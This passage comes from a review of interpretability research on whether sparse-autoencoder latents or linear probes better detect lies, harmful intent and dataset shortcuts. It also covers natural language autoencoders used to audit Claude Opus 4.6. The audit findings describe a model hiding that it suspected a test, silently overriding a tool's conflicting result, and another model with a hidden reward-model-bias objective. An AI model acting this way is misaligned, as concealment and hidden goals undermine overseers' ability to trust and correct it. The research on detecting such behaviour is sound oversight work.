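| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that latents perform similarly to raw activations. But both were close to chance or below it on three of the four sets, so the similarity is weak evidence of how well latents detect lies. On the last set, the probes tended to rate lies as more honest than truthful answers.

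The last column is more informative, though the comparison is imperfect because its probes used activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. These probes scored much higher, and latents again scored within 0.03 of raw activations. The activations therefore contain information about these lies, and the dictionary keeps most of it. The failure was in transferring from one kind of lie to another, and it occurred with both latents and raw activations.

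*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a geometric reason why probes can fail on new combinations of concepts. Because of superposition, concepts unrelated to lying can each add a little to a lie probe's score, so a probe that seems reliable when they occur one at a time may fire on honest text that combines them. The paper finds that sparse autoencoders also fail on new combinations.

### A latent for academic formatting

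Latents can be useful even when they don't improve accuracy. In the biology study, Bricken and colleagues looked up the texts that activated their classifier's most influential latents. One latent counted strongly towards "harmless" and fired on formatting instructions for academic papers, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. This was suspicious because formatting instructions don't make a dangerous question safer.

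The latent fired on 10% to 15% of the examples in three of the synthetic sets, and a large majority of those were harmless. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its training data, but the pattern was unrelated to biology. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, it performed worse on most of the synthetic sets but about the same on the human set.

If the latent had helped to recognise dangerous questions, removing it should have hurt performance on the human set too. The latent apparently provided a shortcut on the synthetic sets. Held-out synthetic questions couldn't reveal this, because the same shortcut worked on them. A probe on raw activations could learn the shortcut just as easily, and it would be harder to notice because the probe's thousands of weights have no labels.

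Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in an early version of their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. Finding this latent let them correct the data before running the comparison, which also helped the raw probe that outperformed the latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for punctuation that distinguished AI-written from human text with a ROC-AUC of 0.82. The dataset had a flaw, in that AI text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. They could also find this flaw by running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say that latents made such flaws considerably easier to find in practice. They also suspect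 that checking an ordinary probe this way would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest signal.

Latents can also expose wrong labels. One latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with a standard grammar dataset, so Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the dataset's sentences. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels, compared with 13% in an earlier check by native speakers. Some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes. The latent also makes mistakes. For example, it fired strongly on "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

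### Choosing latents by their meaning

Sam Marks, who led the study of the model with a hidden objective, disputes what these comparisons show about latents. Marks argues that a classifier on a few latents might generalise no better than a probe even if every latent matched one human concept and none were missing. For example, if harmful intent depended slightly on each of 300 concepts and the dictionary had a perfect latent for each, a classifier limited to 20 latents would still do worse than a probe.

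Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents to use based on what they mean. He and other researchers had done this with a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies, where gender was a misleading clue. They removed gender's influence by switching off latents related to it. This didn't require labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which a new probe would need to learn the difference. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the result less impressive.

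The same approach might help with behaviours for which good examples are hard to collect. Marks mentions the difference between a model giving the answer it believes and giving the answer it thinks the user believes. If the two answers are the same in all the available data, a probe can't learn to tell these behaviours apart, but a person who could recognise the relevant latents might be able to.

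Kantamneni and colleagues tried a partial version of this test, in which a language model instead of a person read the labels of eight latents and ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the ROC-AUC on altered data by 0.024 for living rooms and 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. These gains are small compared with the living-room latent's fall from 0.99 to 0.64. The latent ranked last for living rooms, supposedly about laboratory equipment, scored slightly higher on the French text than the living-room latent (0.648 against 0.640), though the difference could easily be chance.

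Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionary didn't capture the right concepts. Marks is right that performing worse than a probe doesn't show that latents lack clear meanings. But for someone looking for one latent, it matters more that no single latent could separate even the training examples. A latent that isolated harmful intent, as the labels defined it, would have separated them on its own.

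The model's concept of harm might still differ slightly from people's. A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested testing whether latents predict what the model does next, such as refusing, instead of how people label the request. A latent could do well on that test and still predict the human labels less accurately than a probe does.

### Descriptions instead of a fixed list

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, replace the list of latents with free text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector, and another copy reconstructs the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate. A description can mention any concept the model can put into words, including one with no latent.

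Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the descriptions long before the model switched to it, which suggested that the model had wrongly inferred it was the user's native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

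In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis using latents supported this. References to deception appeared only as the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive anyone.

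They also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated this in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent audit the model with the hidden objective. With natural language autoencoders, the agent could find the cause without access to the training data. Ordinary sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the general idea of reward-model bias.

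The descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. The researchers therefore rely mostly on themes that recur over several tokens, and check them with other methods. Each description is about 500 tokens long, which makes the method too slow to run on everything a model writes. A probe or a group of latents could do this with little compute.
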